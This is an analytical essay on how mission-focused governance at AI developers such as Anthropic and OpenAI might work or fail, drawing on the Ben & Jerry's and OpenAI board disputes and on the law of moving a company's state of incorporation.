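Anthropic is asking investors for patience. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that it will spend billions of dollars in its first years as a public company. An ordinary AI developer might do the same in the hope of larger profits later, so this spending shouldn't count as profit given up for the public's benefit.

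Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic plays down the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading of the prospectus, the company will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Its main plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A director who accepts that forecast will find it hard to vote for a long delay, whoever elected him.

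The company also chooses how to measure its public benefit, and experts told Ortutay that this gives it wide leeway. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress toward five goals of its own, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety. Anthropic plans to publish a report every year, twice as often as Delaware requires. The first one ends with a commentary from the trust. The trustees could use that space to criticize the company publicly without needing anyone's vote.

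In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*, Frazier (2026) and the law professor Roberto Tallarita discussed the prospectus as an experiment in corporate governance. Anthropic also used the word "experiment" in 2023, when it said it was not ready to hold the trust up as an example to others. The word still fits, since no public dispute between the trust and the founders appears to have tested the arrangement.

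Anthropic and Mowshowitz disagree mainly about what the trust is for. In 2023 Anthropic said the trust would leave ordinary commercial decisions alone and concentrate on extreme risks. It might, for example, make sure the company's leaders tested models for catastrophic dangers before trying to be first to market. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over afterward. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

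The trust's membership supports his view. In October the trustees were Shah, who runs a global health organization; Bernanke; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the expertise it wants on the trust, but none of the four made a career in that field. If the founders disagreed about a model with the directors chosen by the trust, the founders would usually have the stronger technical case. The trustees would then have to decide whether to keep backing directors who lacked the expertise to answer it.

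## What happened when boards put mission above investors

Two boards have openly acted against their investors, using powers like those of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's directors tried to stop the sale of the company's ice cream in Israeli settlements, and in 2023, OpenAI's directors tried to remove Sam Altman. Ben & Jerry's directors failed mainly because they legally controlled too little of the company. OpenAI's directors had all the legal power they needed, but they failed because nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

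### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben & Jerry's was a Vermont company known for supporting progressive causes. By 1999 its stock had fallen almost 50 percent from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought it. Fried and Reiter give a detailed account of what followed. (Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.)

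To win the deal, Unilever agreed to share control of the company with an independent board. Nine of the board's 11 seats went to directors who chose their own successors and could be removed only by one another. These directors had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and brand, and could block any use of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever filled the other two seats, appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

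Vermont law made this division easy. It lets the shareholders of a close corporation, a company with few owners, restrict the board's powers as they see fit or abolish the board. It also requires directors to serve the corporation's best interests, without putting shareholders first as Delaware law does.

The board and Unilever kept their disputes private for about two decades. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a plant in Waterbury, Vermont.

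### The decision on sales in Israel

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel under license since the late 1980s. His license also covered territory that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. Activists began pressing the board to end sales in that territory around 2014, and in July 2020 the board told management to plan for it. But Israeli law forbids a company to sell in some areas under Israeli control and refuse to sell in others, so Zinger continued to sell in all of them.

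On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. The company also said it would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had added that promise against the board's wishes, and the board told NBC that the statement did not reflect its position.

More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. At least six of them ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. Zinger sued Ben & Jerry's and Unilever in the United States, and other plaintiffs filed two class actions in Israel. Unilever's investors also unsuccessfully sued it, alleging that it hid the risks of the dispute.

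In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger, a licensee whose contract was about to expire, by making him the owner of the business. The settlement lets him sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names, in Israel and the disputed territory, for as long as he likes.

The board sued Unilever the following month, and the two sides settled in December. Unilever promised $5 million to human rights groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on almonds from Palestinian farmers. In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had broken these promises and blocked the board's public statements, which Unilever denied.

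Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit, which immediately disqualified Mittal and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the parent company's two appointees on the board. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

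### What the dispute cost

Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value in a very short period around the announcement. The Fortune article *Harvard Law: Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months.

The board probably caused only part of this. Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, and rising commodity prices were hurting its margins. By Gioino's count, state pension funds sold almost $1 billion of holdings, less than 1 percent of a company then worth about $150 billion. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in September 2022, but he had also botched a bid for part of the drug company GSK, and the activist investor Nelson Peltz had just joined Unilever's board.

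The directors failed to stop the sales and ended up making them permanent. But they won promises worth at least $25 million for causes they supported, though how much Unilever has paid is in dispute.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit board had far more power than Ben & Jerry's board. The nonprofit's directors elected one another and controlled the whole for-profit business. OpenAI had advised investors in writing to treat their money "in the spirit of a donation".

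Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion to OpenAI and had no seat on its board. Documents from the Musk lawsuit, which GeekWire reviewed, show that since 2019 Microsoft had held approval rights over "Major Decisions", including mergers, dissolution and changes of structure. The list did not include the choice of chief executive.

In November 2023 the board had six members: Altman; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Sutskever and the three outsiders acted together against the other two.

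| Date in November 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 16 | The four directors tell Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she will be interim chief executive. |
| Friday 17 | They fire Altman on a video call at noon and remove Brockman from the board. Murati warns Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before the call. |
| Saturday 18 | Microsoft prepares a new subsidiary that could employ OpenAI's staff. |
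| Sunday 19 | The board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch. Microsoft says it will hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. |
| Monday 20 | About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threaten to join Microsoft unless the board resigns and Altman returns. Murati and Sutskever sign the letter. |
| Tuesday 21 | Altman discusses candidates for a new board with Microsoft's executives. That night OpenAI announces his return. |

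Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

During the crisis, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". The director had the better legal argument, because the board owed its duties to the nonprofit's purpose and not to investors. But Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI's staff, so destroying the company would no longer stop the work. The same people would have continued it at Microsoft, which had no nonprofit board above it.

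The offer also protected the staff from losing money by leaving. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, confirmed in a deposition that hiring them would have cost roughly $25 billion, including compensation for the OpenAI equity they would lose. That is an average of about $32 million for each of the 770 employees. Some of them surely signed out of loyalty to Altman or anger at the board, but few people in their position would have wanted the company to collapse.

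### What witnesses said in 2026

The directors said at the time only that Altman was not "consistently candid" with them, but testimony in the Musk trial gave a fuller account of their reasons. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year collecting evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", which he set out in a 52-page document. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that McCauley described resistance to oversight, lies and complaints from senior leaders. She and Toner had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that Murati accused Altman of telling different people opposite things.

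Altman said there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

On this evidence, the directors were trying to regain their ability to supervise the company. They worried about safety too, but they don't seem to have fired Altman over one dangerous model. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk paid to testify, said that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing its mission. An ordinary company's board could also fire an executive it didn't trust.

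Sutskever stood by the decision to fire Sam Altman but faulted his fellow directors for rushing, for inexperience and for accepting legal advice that "wasn't very good", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. He also confirmed that after the firing the remaining directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Microsoft had approval rights over mergers, so it could probably have blocked the deal.

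The trial also revealed Microsoft's influence over the choice of new directors. Nadella opposed Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined the board. Asked why none of his suggestions had a background in safety, he said he did not think safety was the problem, GeekWire reported. He also said that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored him. According to People Matters, McCauley thought Nadella wanted the old leadership back, but he denied demanding it.

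Nadella's denial may well be accurate, because he didn't need to demand anything. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* reports him saying that he feared a mass departure of OpenAI's staff and wanted to keep them away from competitors. His job offer met that goal whether or not Altman returned to OpenAI.

### Why Fried and Reiter distrust guardians

Critics usually worry that mission guardians will give in to investors. Fried and Reiter accept that danger but argue that guardians can also do too much:

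- Benefiting society is an open-ended goal, unlike making a profit, so a company can't design incentives that reward guardians for achieving it.
- Guardians choose their own successors, and investors can't replace them. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals".
- With no incentives or accountability to restrain them, guardians may harm investors and also set back their own mission.

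Fried and Reiter call this combined harm "double trouble", and the chance of it "Ben & Jerry's risk". They recommend that companies with guardians give investors a way to remove them, as Anthropic did with its failsafe. They also predict that few companies will copy the version in which investors have no way to remove the guardians. Gioino notes that neither Sutskever nor Murati installed guardians when they founded their own AI companies.

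The argument explains well why guardians might ignore investors' losses, but less clearly why they would fail at their own mission, since people who care only about a mission have good reason to pursue it effectively. Fried and Reiter suggest that Ben & Jerry's directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or may have cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. OpenAI's directors also seem to have misjudged their position. Accountability to investors might reduce such failures of judgment, but mostly by discouraging directors from acting at all.

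It is also uncertain whether OpenAI became less safe. Fried and Reiter point out that Altman stayed while most of the old directors and some of the most safety-minded researchers left. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. Shortly after Sutskever left in May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team he had helped lead, which worked on the safety of future models.

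Sutskever wrote in his farewell message (Fortune, 2024) that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI under Altman. People leaving a company often say such things, so the message is weak evidence. The powers of the new board's safety committee are stronger evidence, because the committee has since formally asked for two delays. Nobody knows whether the old board would have achieved more by staying quiet and keeping its seats.

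### Hershey and Novo Nordisk

Boards that choose their own members control some successful companies. A charitable trust holds about 80 percent of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey, and its trustees choose their own successors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the directors of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk.

Fried and Reiter don't count Hershey or Novo Nordisk as a counterexample, because both missions depend on profit and so benefit, as the other investors do, when the company makes more money. Hershey's trust supports a school, so its trustees would violate their duty if they let the company's directors sacrifice profit to other goals. Novo Nordisk's foundation pays for medical research and humanitarian work out of the company's earnings. An AI developer's guardians, however, might have to give up a profitable model to protect the public.

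Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia also have controlling bodies with a mission, but they have no outside investors whose profits those bodies could sacrifice. That leaves Fried and Reiter with three companies: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The distinction is sound but not absolute, because the OpenAI Foundation's charitable budget also depends on the company's success. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that this could make its directors less willing to sacrifice profit.

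### Guardians who do too little

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review that Fried and Reiter cite, concludes that a drift from social purpose toward profit may be "inevitable". It describes employees paid in stock as "superstakeholders", who will care more about profit than about the mission. The $25 billion estimate for hiring OpenAI's staff suggests how large that financial interest can be.

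Roberto Tallarita wrote in 2023 that even creative governance structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive" at companies that need large investments. Evidence from the Musk case supports him. According to Murati's deposition, Altman told employees in 2022 that OpenAI had to reach $100 million in revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment.

Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, examines bargaining power more broadly. "Aligned structuring" is his term for dividing a startup's control and profits in a way meant to put the public interest first. He argues that formal rights such as board seats are only part of control, because mission-minded directors depend on other people for what the company needs:

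- Investors control its money and can withhold the next round of funding.
- Large technology companies control much of its computing power.
- Founders have knowledge that outside directors lack.

Directors who share the public's interests completely may still give in if the alternative is watching the company fail. Their independence can also mean they know less about the technology than the people they supervise, so they may miss a danger that a founder would have noticed.

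Weiss is skeptical of profit caps for a similar reason. A cap doesn't restrain an investor that mainly wants something other than a return on its shares. In a 2019 email, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, also doubted that OpenAI's cap was "terribly constraining" and expected Microsoft to earn far more by selling cloud computing.

OpenAI's history fits both worries. For years its directors had so little influence over the business that they could be unaware of the launch of ChatGPT, its most important product. They then used their most drastic power, firing the chief executive, and gave his interim replacement less than a day's notice. A board that had insisted earlier on regular reports and approval of major launches might not have needed to fire him.

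### What two failures can support

Fried and Reiter emphasize that the arrangement broke down publicly at both companies whose investors couldn't remove the guardians. But Ben & Jerry's arrangement had lasted about 21 years by then, and OpenAI's for-profit structure nearly five, which makes two breakdowns in about 26 combined years of operation. Fried and Reiter accept that such arrangements may work tolerably for a long time, or even indefinitely.

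Public breakdowns are also much easier to count than quiet successes. Fried and Reiter's evidence that the board saved the Waterbury plant comes from a lawsuit the board filed 14 years later. If guardians privately persuaded a company to drop a dangerous project, outsiders might never hear of it.

Ben & Jerry's is also an awkward precedent because its directors may have exceeded their mandate. That mandate was to preserve a historical social mission that the company's articles called "nonpartisan", and Fried and Reiter argue that it didn't cover taking a position on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. If that is right, the case mainly illustrates the danger of directors stretching a vague mission, which a narrower mission would have reduced. It is less informative about directors who act within their mission, as an AI developer's directors would if they stopped a dangerous release.

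The legal arrangements largely decided the outcome at Ben & Jerry's. Unilever could influence the company's announcement because it appointed the chief executive, and its control of operations let it transfer the Israeli business to Zinger. The directors claimed that the 2000 agreement forbade the transfer, but they settled before a court ruled. A clearer right to veto trademark sales might have saved the directors' policy, at least until Unilever found another way around it.

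Better-drafted governing documents would have made little difference at OpenAI. No court overturned Altman's dismissal, and investors had no votes to reverse it. The board gave in because it needed its employees, who were free to resign and whom Microsoft could afford to hire. Even Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he never got a clear explanation for the dismissal. The directors could have prepared better, for example by showing senior staff their evidence and having a permanent successor ready. That might have persuaded more employees to stay, but they would still have had a financial interest in Altman's return.

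A power to remove guardians would not have protected the mission in either case. Unilever could have used it to dismiss Ben & Jerry's directors in 2021 and keep the ice cream on sale. OpenAI's investors could have used it to reinstate Altman, which the staff achieved without it within five days. Fried and Reiter's remedy therefore protects investors much better than the public, as they partly concede when they say that it makes guardians more likely to do too little.

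### When rivals have no guardians

Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two companies can do the public much good. If a developer gives up a profitable project for its mission, rivals without guardians will rush to take it up, and the developer's own engineers may leave to build it elsewhere. Fried and Reiter cite Anthropic, which said in February 2026 that it would stop pausing work on dangerous models once a competitor had released a comparable one.

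This argument is strongest when rivals can already build the same thing. If rivals are six months behind, a developer that withholds a model capable of finding security flaws gives software companies up to six months to fix those flaws. Some safety measures also don't involve abandoning a project that rivals could pick up. For example, a board that makes its staff contain models properly during testing may delay a launch a little, but competitors can't cancel the benefit by being careless with their own models.

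## Moving a company to another state of incorporation

Most of the safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic depend on a Delaware charter, and a company can reincorporate in another state without moving any employees. The new state's law then governs what directors do, though claims over their earlier conduct survive the move. Special shares and safety clauses carry over only if the new charter repeats them.

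### How a corporation leaves Delaware

Section 266 of Delaware's corporate code lets a corporation convert into a company of another state. The board approves the move and recommends it to the stockholders, who vote on it. The company then files a certificate of conversion in Delaware and formation papers in the new state. It remains the same legal person, with the same property, contracts and debts, but it has a new charter.

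The move needs a majority of the outstanding voting shares, so unvoted shares count against it. Until August 2022, a conversion required every stockholder's consent, so companies that wanted to leave usually created an empty corporation in the new state and merged into it, which took only a majority. They can still do that.

Some stockholders who oppose a move have an appraisal right, which lets them demand cash for their shares. Holders of listed shares, or of a class with more than 2,000 registered owners, generally don't have this right if they receive shares in the converted company. A private AI developer with fewer registered owners could face a large bill. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, opponents who held 1 percent of the company could demand about $8.5 billion.

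### Old claims and new duties

Under section 266, directors remain liable for what they did before a conversion, and Delaware law still governs those acts. The company must also agree that it can be sued in Delaware over obligations it incurred while incorporated there. Delaware's courts continued to handle the dispute over Elon Musk's pay for another 18 months after Tesla left the state. If OpenAI's directors breached their oversight duty before the Hugging Face attack, a later move to Nevada would not excuse them.

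The new state's limits on who may sue could still hinder claims that arose before the move, if its courts treat those limits as procedure and apply them to such claims.

The new state's law sets directors' duties for anything they do after the move. In Nevada, directors ordinarily owe damages only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. A Delaware charter can't excuse directors who consciously ignore warnings of danger, but under Nevada law a stockholder would have to show that ignoring the warnings amounted to intentional misconduct.

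Nevada also expressly allows the directors of an ordinary corporation to consider customers, the community and society. Moving there would therefore give a cautious board more freedom to delay a model, but it would also make a reckless board harder to sue.

### TripAdvisor's move to Nevada

Moving a company to a more lenient state may benefit its directors personally. In *Maffei v. Palkon*, stockholders argued that Delaware's courts should examine such a move as closely as any other deal in which insiders have a stake.

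The travel site TripAdvisor and its parent, Liberty TripAdvisor Holdings, decided in 2023 to move their incorporation from Delaware to Nevada. The law firm Morris James (2025) reports that TripAdvisor's board had been told in presentations that stockholders find it harder in Nevada than in Delaware to bring claims against directors, officers and controlling stockholders. A stockholder with more than half the votes supported the move, but the other stockholders voted overwhelmingly against it.

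In 2024, Laster, who also decided the Meta case, applied Delaware's strictest standard, which would require the insiders to prove that the move was entirely fair. He reasoned that the move would lower the controlling stockholder's risk of liability, a benefit the other stockholders would not share.

The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed him in February 2025. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Applies Business Judgment Rule* explains that the justices considered the benefit too hypothetical, because nobody had identified a claim that the move would defeat. The business judgment rule therefore protected the decision, even if it favored the controlling stockholder.

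An important limit on the ruling is that the plaintiffs had alleged no existing or threatened litigation, as Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Chancery Court, Holds Business Judgment Review Applicable* (2025) emphasizes. Cleary Gottlieb's *No Exit Tax* similarly ties the holding to the plaintiffs not having alleged that the conversion would impair "particular litigation claims".

A board that expects the company's next model to provoke lawsuits can therefore move the company to Nevada before anyone threatens to sue, and a court will ordinarily defer to that decision. Directors have less freedom once a dispute has begun. If an OpenAI stockholder had already threatened to sue over the Hugging Face attack, for example, the directors might have to show that a move to Nevada was fair.

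### Tesla's move to Texas

Tesla left Delaware in 2024, after a judge there struck down Musk's pay package. A committee of one independent director recommended Texas. Tesla sought the majority that section 266 requires, and also a majority of the votes from stockholders other than Musk and his brother Kimbal. It won both on June 13, with more than 80 percent of the votes cast in favor.

Under *Maffei*, Tesla probably didn't need the second approval it sought. Its outside stockholders agreed to the move, whereas TripAdvisor's opposed that company's move.

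When Tesla's stockholders approved its move to Texas, they could not know how the state would later change its corporate law. In May 2025 Texas let listed corporations set a minimum stake, of up to 3 percent of the shares, that stockholders must own before bringing a derivative suit. Within days Tesla's board adopted the full 3 percent, a stake then worth more than $30 billion. Stockholders who approve a move accept the new state's future laws as well as its current ones, and a later law may matter more than anything in the proposal they voted on.

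### xAI's path from benefit corporation to SpaceX subsidiary

xAI has never needed to leave Delaware. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a record from Nevada's business portal, gives March 9, 2023, as the date of X.AI Corp.'s formation.

xAI's founders chose Nevada's version of the public benefit corporation. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, the company committed to having a "material positive impact" on society and the environment, and Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and to publish a report on its public impact.

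These commitments lasted little more than a year. By May 2024, xAI had given up its benefit status without announcing it publicly. The decision was up to its directors and stockholders. At the time, Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission.

xAI was no longer a benefit corporation when investors valued it at $50 billion in late 2024, but even corporate lawyers missed the change. *From Algorithms to Altruism*, from the law firm Farrell Fritz, suggested that the investors might have overlooked the risks of xAI's benefit corporation structure. Nevada's online filing index would not have helped the lawyers much, since the 2023 version listed xAI only as a domestic corporation with for-profit articles.

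In March 2025 xAI combined with Musk's social network X in an exchange of shares that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. Both ended up under a new Nevada parent, X.AI Holdings Corp., which had billions of dollars in debt by early 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026).

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, then bought the parent. The terms are in SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), which the companies signed on Saturday, January 31, for completion the following Monday. The deal needed approval from:

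- X.AI Holdings' only director
- holders of a majority of the votes of all its stock
- holders of a majority of the votes of its preferred stock, which investors typically hold
- SpaceX's board and holders of a majority of its votes.

Two days is too short for an ordinary stockholder meeting, so a few large holders probably approved the deal in writing. Stockholders who hadn't consented could demand the fair value of their shares in cash. The company had until ten days after the merger to notify them of this right, so some may have learned of it only after the deal closed.

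Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. Employees and others who worked for the company could take $75.46 a share in cash instead for some of their stock. At that price, xAI's issued shares were worth about $241 billion. The companies expected to make routine filings under antitrust, foreign investment and securities law, but no official had to decide whether the merger was good for society.

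The deal also changed xAI's legal form. X.AI Holdings Corp. became a SpaceX subsidiary and then merged into a Nevada limited liability company, now called X.AI Holdings LLC, which SpaceX wholly owns. Nevada law still governs the LLC's internal affairs, but the former xAI stockholders who took shares now own stock in SpaceX, which SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026) identifies as a Texas corporation. Texas law governs the duties SpaceX's directors owe them. Disputes over the merger agreement go to the Texas Business Court in Dallas County, without a jury.

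xAI had dropped its promise to benefit society before either merger. In the 2026 merger, the preferred stockholders gave up their separate vote in exchange for ordinary SpaceX shares. The people xAI had promised to benefit in 2023 had no vote at any stage.

### Who would have to agree to a move by OpenAI or Anthropic

If OpenAI Group wanted to become a Nevada corporation while still private, or Anthropic wanted to become a Texas corporation, the company would convert under section 266 and keep its headquarters in San Francisco.

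| Whose consent | OpenAI Group to Nevada | Anthropic to Texas |
|---|---|---|
| The board | Required | Required; the trust elects four of the seven directors |
| Holders of a majority of the voting stock | Required | Required; the founders' Class F share is enough |
| The holder of the special share | The Foundation's, if the new charter changes the mission or weakens Class N | The trust's, if the old charter protects Class T against conversions |
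| Other stockholders | Any investor with a veto by contract | Employees', if Class E votes on conversions; Class N holders', if the law gives them a vote |
| A safety committee | The Foundation's, if the move changes how OpenAI handles safety | None known |
| An attorney general | None, though California may be entitled to notice | None |

### OpenAI Group moves to Nevada

The Foundation owns about 22.5 percent of OpenAI Group and Microsoft about 23.3 percent. If each share has one vote on a conversion and the Class N stock has none, the two could approve a conversion with the votes of a little over 4 percent more of the shares. The other stockholders could in theory approve one even if both opposed it. Before the 2025 restructuring, Microsoft also had approval rights over changes of structure, and it may have kept some of those rights.

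The Foundation's vetoes matter more than its votes. The memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) describes a veto over charter or bylaw changes that would particularly harm the holder of Class N, including changes made "by way of merger or otherwise". The reference to mergers could decide a lawsuit. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court gave preferred stockholders a separate vote on a merger that would eliminate their rights, because the company's charter covered changes made by merger. A lower court had ruled the other way in 1989 on a charter without such wording.

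The Foundation could therefore block a Nevada charter that took away its power to choose directors. It would have a weaker case against one that copied the Delaware charter word for word. It could argue that Nevada law makes the same words less valuable, but it would have to show that the change harms the Foundation more than it harms other stockholders.

California's right to notice depends on similar distinctions. The Foundation must give Attorney General Rob Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to any of four things:

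- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the mission in "the PBC Delaware charter"
- an amendment to that charter that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces the rights of Class N
- the relocation of either organization's headquarters outside California.

Reincorporation is not on this list, but a change of headquarters is. OpenAI could argue that the lawyers would have listed reincorporation too if they had wanted it covered.

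Bonta could reply that a conversion amends the Delaware charter by replacing all of it. That argument should succeed if the Nevada charter weakens the mission or the Class N rights. If the new charter preserves both, the Foundation would seem to have nothing to report.

The Foundation has to give notice before "consenting", so the duty might not arise if the conversion doesn't need its consent. Bonta could argue that voting its shares in favor is a form of consent, but the Foundation could abstain and let other stockholders approve the move.

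Other clauses give California some protection even without notice:

- **The safety rule.** As Not For Private Gain's *November Update* notes, the attorneys general required the PBC's charter to contain the safety-only rule. If a Nevada charter omitted it, Bonta could go to court in San Francisco. The PBC didn't sign the memorandum, so he would have to argue that the Foundation should have used its control to prevent the omission.
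- **The Foundation's duties.** The Foundation is a separate corporation and would remain in Delaware. Its directors would still owe their duties to the mission under Delaware law, and Delaware's attorney general could sue them for letting the PBC escape it.
- **Termination.** Neither side can end the memorandum alone, so a conversion would not cancel it.

Under the memorandum, the Foundation keeps its control and vetoes only while it holds "Class N Common Stock". If a merger gave it an equivalent share under another name, OpenAI could claim that the condition was no longer met. A court would probably reject such a technical argument, but the Foundation could avoid the dispute by insisting that the new share keep the same name.

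Bonta might learn of the plan anyway at one of his office's quarterly meetings with OpenAI's executives. But the next meeting could easily come too late, because a private company can approve a conversion in a few days if enough stockholders agree in writing.

If notice is due, it must contain all the material facts. An incomplete notice doesn't count as filed, so the 21 days would not start.

### Anthropic moves to Texas

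The founders' Class F share would win the stockholder vote, but the trust's directors could refuse to propose the move.

This protection again depends on the trust filling its empty seat. Otherwise the board could split three to three, and Dario Amodei could send the proposal to the stockholders if he can still break ties. loops notes that the pre-listing charter denied the chief executive that power when he had a conflict of interest.

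The trust might then have to rely on its share, but the share's class vote on harmful charter amendments may not apply, because a conversion is not an ordinary amendment. The trust would need wording that covers conversions, much as the stockholders in *Avatex* needed wording that covered mergers. The pre-listing charter required the trust's consent to turn its share into ordinary stock, but that would not clearly stop a Texas charter from giving the trust a Class T share with fewer powers.

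If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, the founders might also avoid this question by asking employees to help them do so before the move.

A friendlier move could leave the trust intact. The trust is a separate arrangement under Delaware law, which would still bind its trustees while they held a share in a Texas company. Texas law would determine the share's rights. Texas also has a public benefit corporation statute, so Anthropic could keep a duty to balance profit against the public's interests. But Texas judges would not have to follow Cook's ruling in the MPower case, so directors could not be sure of the same protection when they put safety first.

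Stockholders could lose much of their power to sue. In Delaware, someone with a single Anthropic share can try to bring a derivative suit over a failure to monitor AI risk. If Anthropic moved to Texas and adopted the maximum ownership threshold for such suits, as Tesla did, plaintiffs would need stock worth about $45 billion at the company's $1.5 trillion valuation. Few besides the founders and the largest business partners could meet that requirement.

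Shareholders who opposed the move could not demand cash for their Class A shares, because those shares are listed. But the exception for listed shares applies class by class, and Class N is not listed. Amazon and Google, which hold Class N, might therefore have the right to demand cash, called an appraisal right, even though they can't vote on the move. They could also sell their shares, which Lichtenberg notes become Class A when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. The possibility of having to pay them billions of dollars would give Anthropic a reason to get their agreement first.

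### Which protections survive

A conversion leaves the company in existence, but a merger can end it. If a buyer pays cash for an AI developer, the old stockholders usually lose their right to continue a derivative suit, as Massey's stockholders did. The buyer's directors owe their duties to the buyer and its stockholders, and they need not adopt the developer's mission unless the law or the merger agreement requires it.

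In a sale of assets, the developer continues to exist, but the buyer can acquire its models and data centers without adopting its charter. Delaware requires the board and the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock to approve a sale of substantially all of a company's assets. The OpenAI Foundation can also veto sales of material assets. Under its pre-listing charter, Anthropic had to notify its trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model.

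Even a veto over asset sales can't stop employees from leaving, because they aren't company assets. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to join Microsoft, and they wouldn't have needed approval from any stockholder or director to do so.

The table shows what happens if nobody negotiates a replacement for a protection that would lapse. The merger column covers mergers in which another company absorbs the developer.

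| Protection | Reincorporation | Loss of PBC status | Merger | Sale of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiduciary duties | Continue under the new state's law; old law still covers past conduct | Continue, with stockholders' interests as the goal | The buyer's directors owe duties to the buyer and its stockholders | Stay with the seller's directors, who now oversee the proceeds |
| PBC duties | Continue only if the company adopts the new state's version | End | End unless the surviving company is a PBC | Stay with the seller and do not bind the buyer |
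| Class vetoes, such as OpenAI's Class N | Continue only if the new charter repeats them; the old charter may let the holder block the move | Continue; OpenAI's Foundation could veto a change to the mission | End with the old shares, though the holder may be able to block the merger first | Stay at the seller; OpenAI's Foundation can veto a material sale |
| Contracts with a state, such as OpenAI's memorandum | Continue to bind the Foundation | Continue to bind the Foundation | Still bind the Foundation, but terms tied to Class N may lapse | Still bind the Foundation, but not the buyer |
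| Charitable restrictions | Continue to bind the Foundation and its assets | Continue to bind the Foundation and its assets | Cover whatever the Foundation receives for its shares | Cover the Foundation's shares in the seller and any proceeds it receives |

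## What the location of headquarters adds

A company can change its state of incorporation by filing papers, but its headquarters state has power over things that are harder to move, such as staff, offices and computers. This power covers how the company treats its workers, and it can cover models that the company tests but never sells. It rarely extends to how the company chooses its directors.

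American and European courts mostly let a company operate in one place under the corporate law of another. China allows this too, but in 2026 it forced Meta to give up an AI company that had already moved from Beijing to Singapore.

### OpenAI's promise to stay in California

In its October 2025 memorandum with the California Department of Justice, OpenAI agreed to keep both the Foundation and the PBC headquartered in California. The promise is subject to the Foundation board's ability to advance the mission and to both boards' fiduciary duties under Delaware law.

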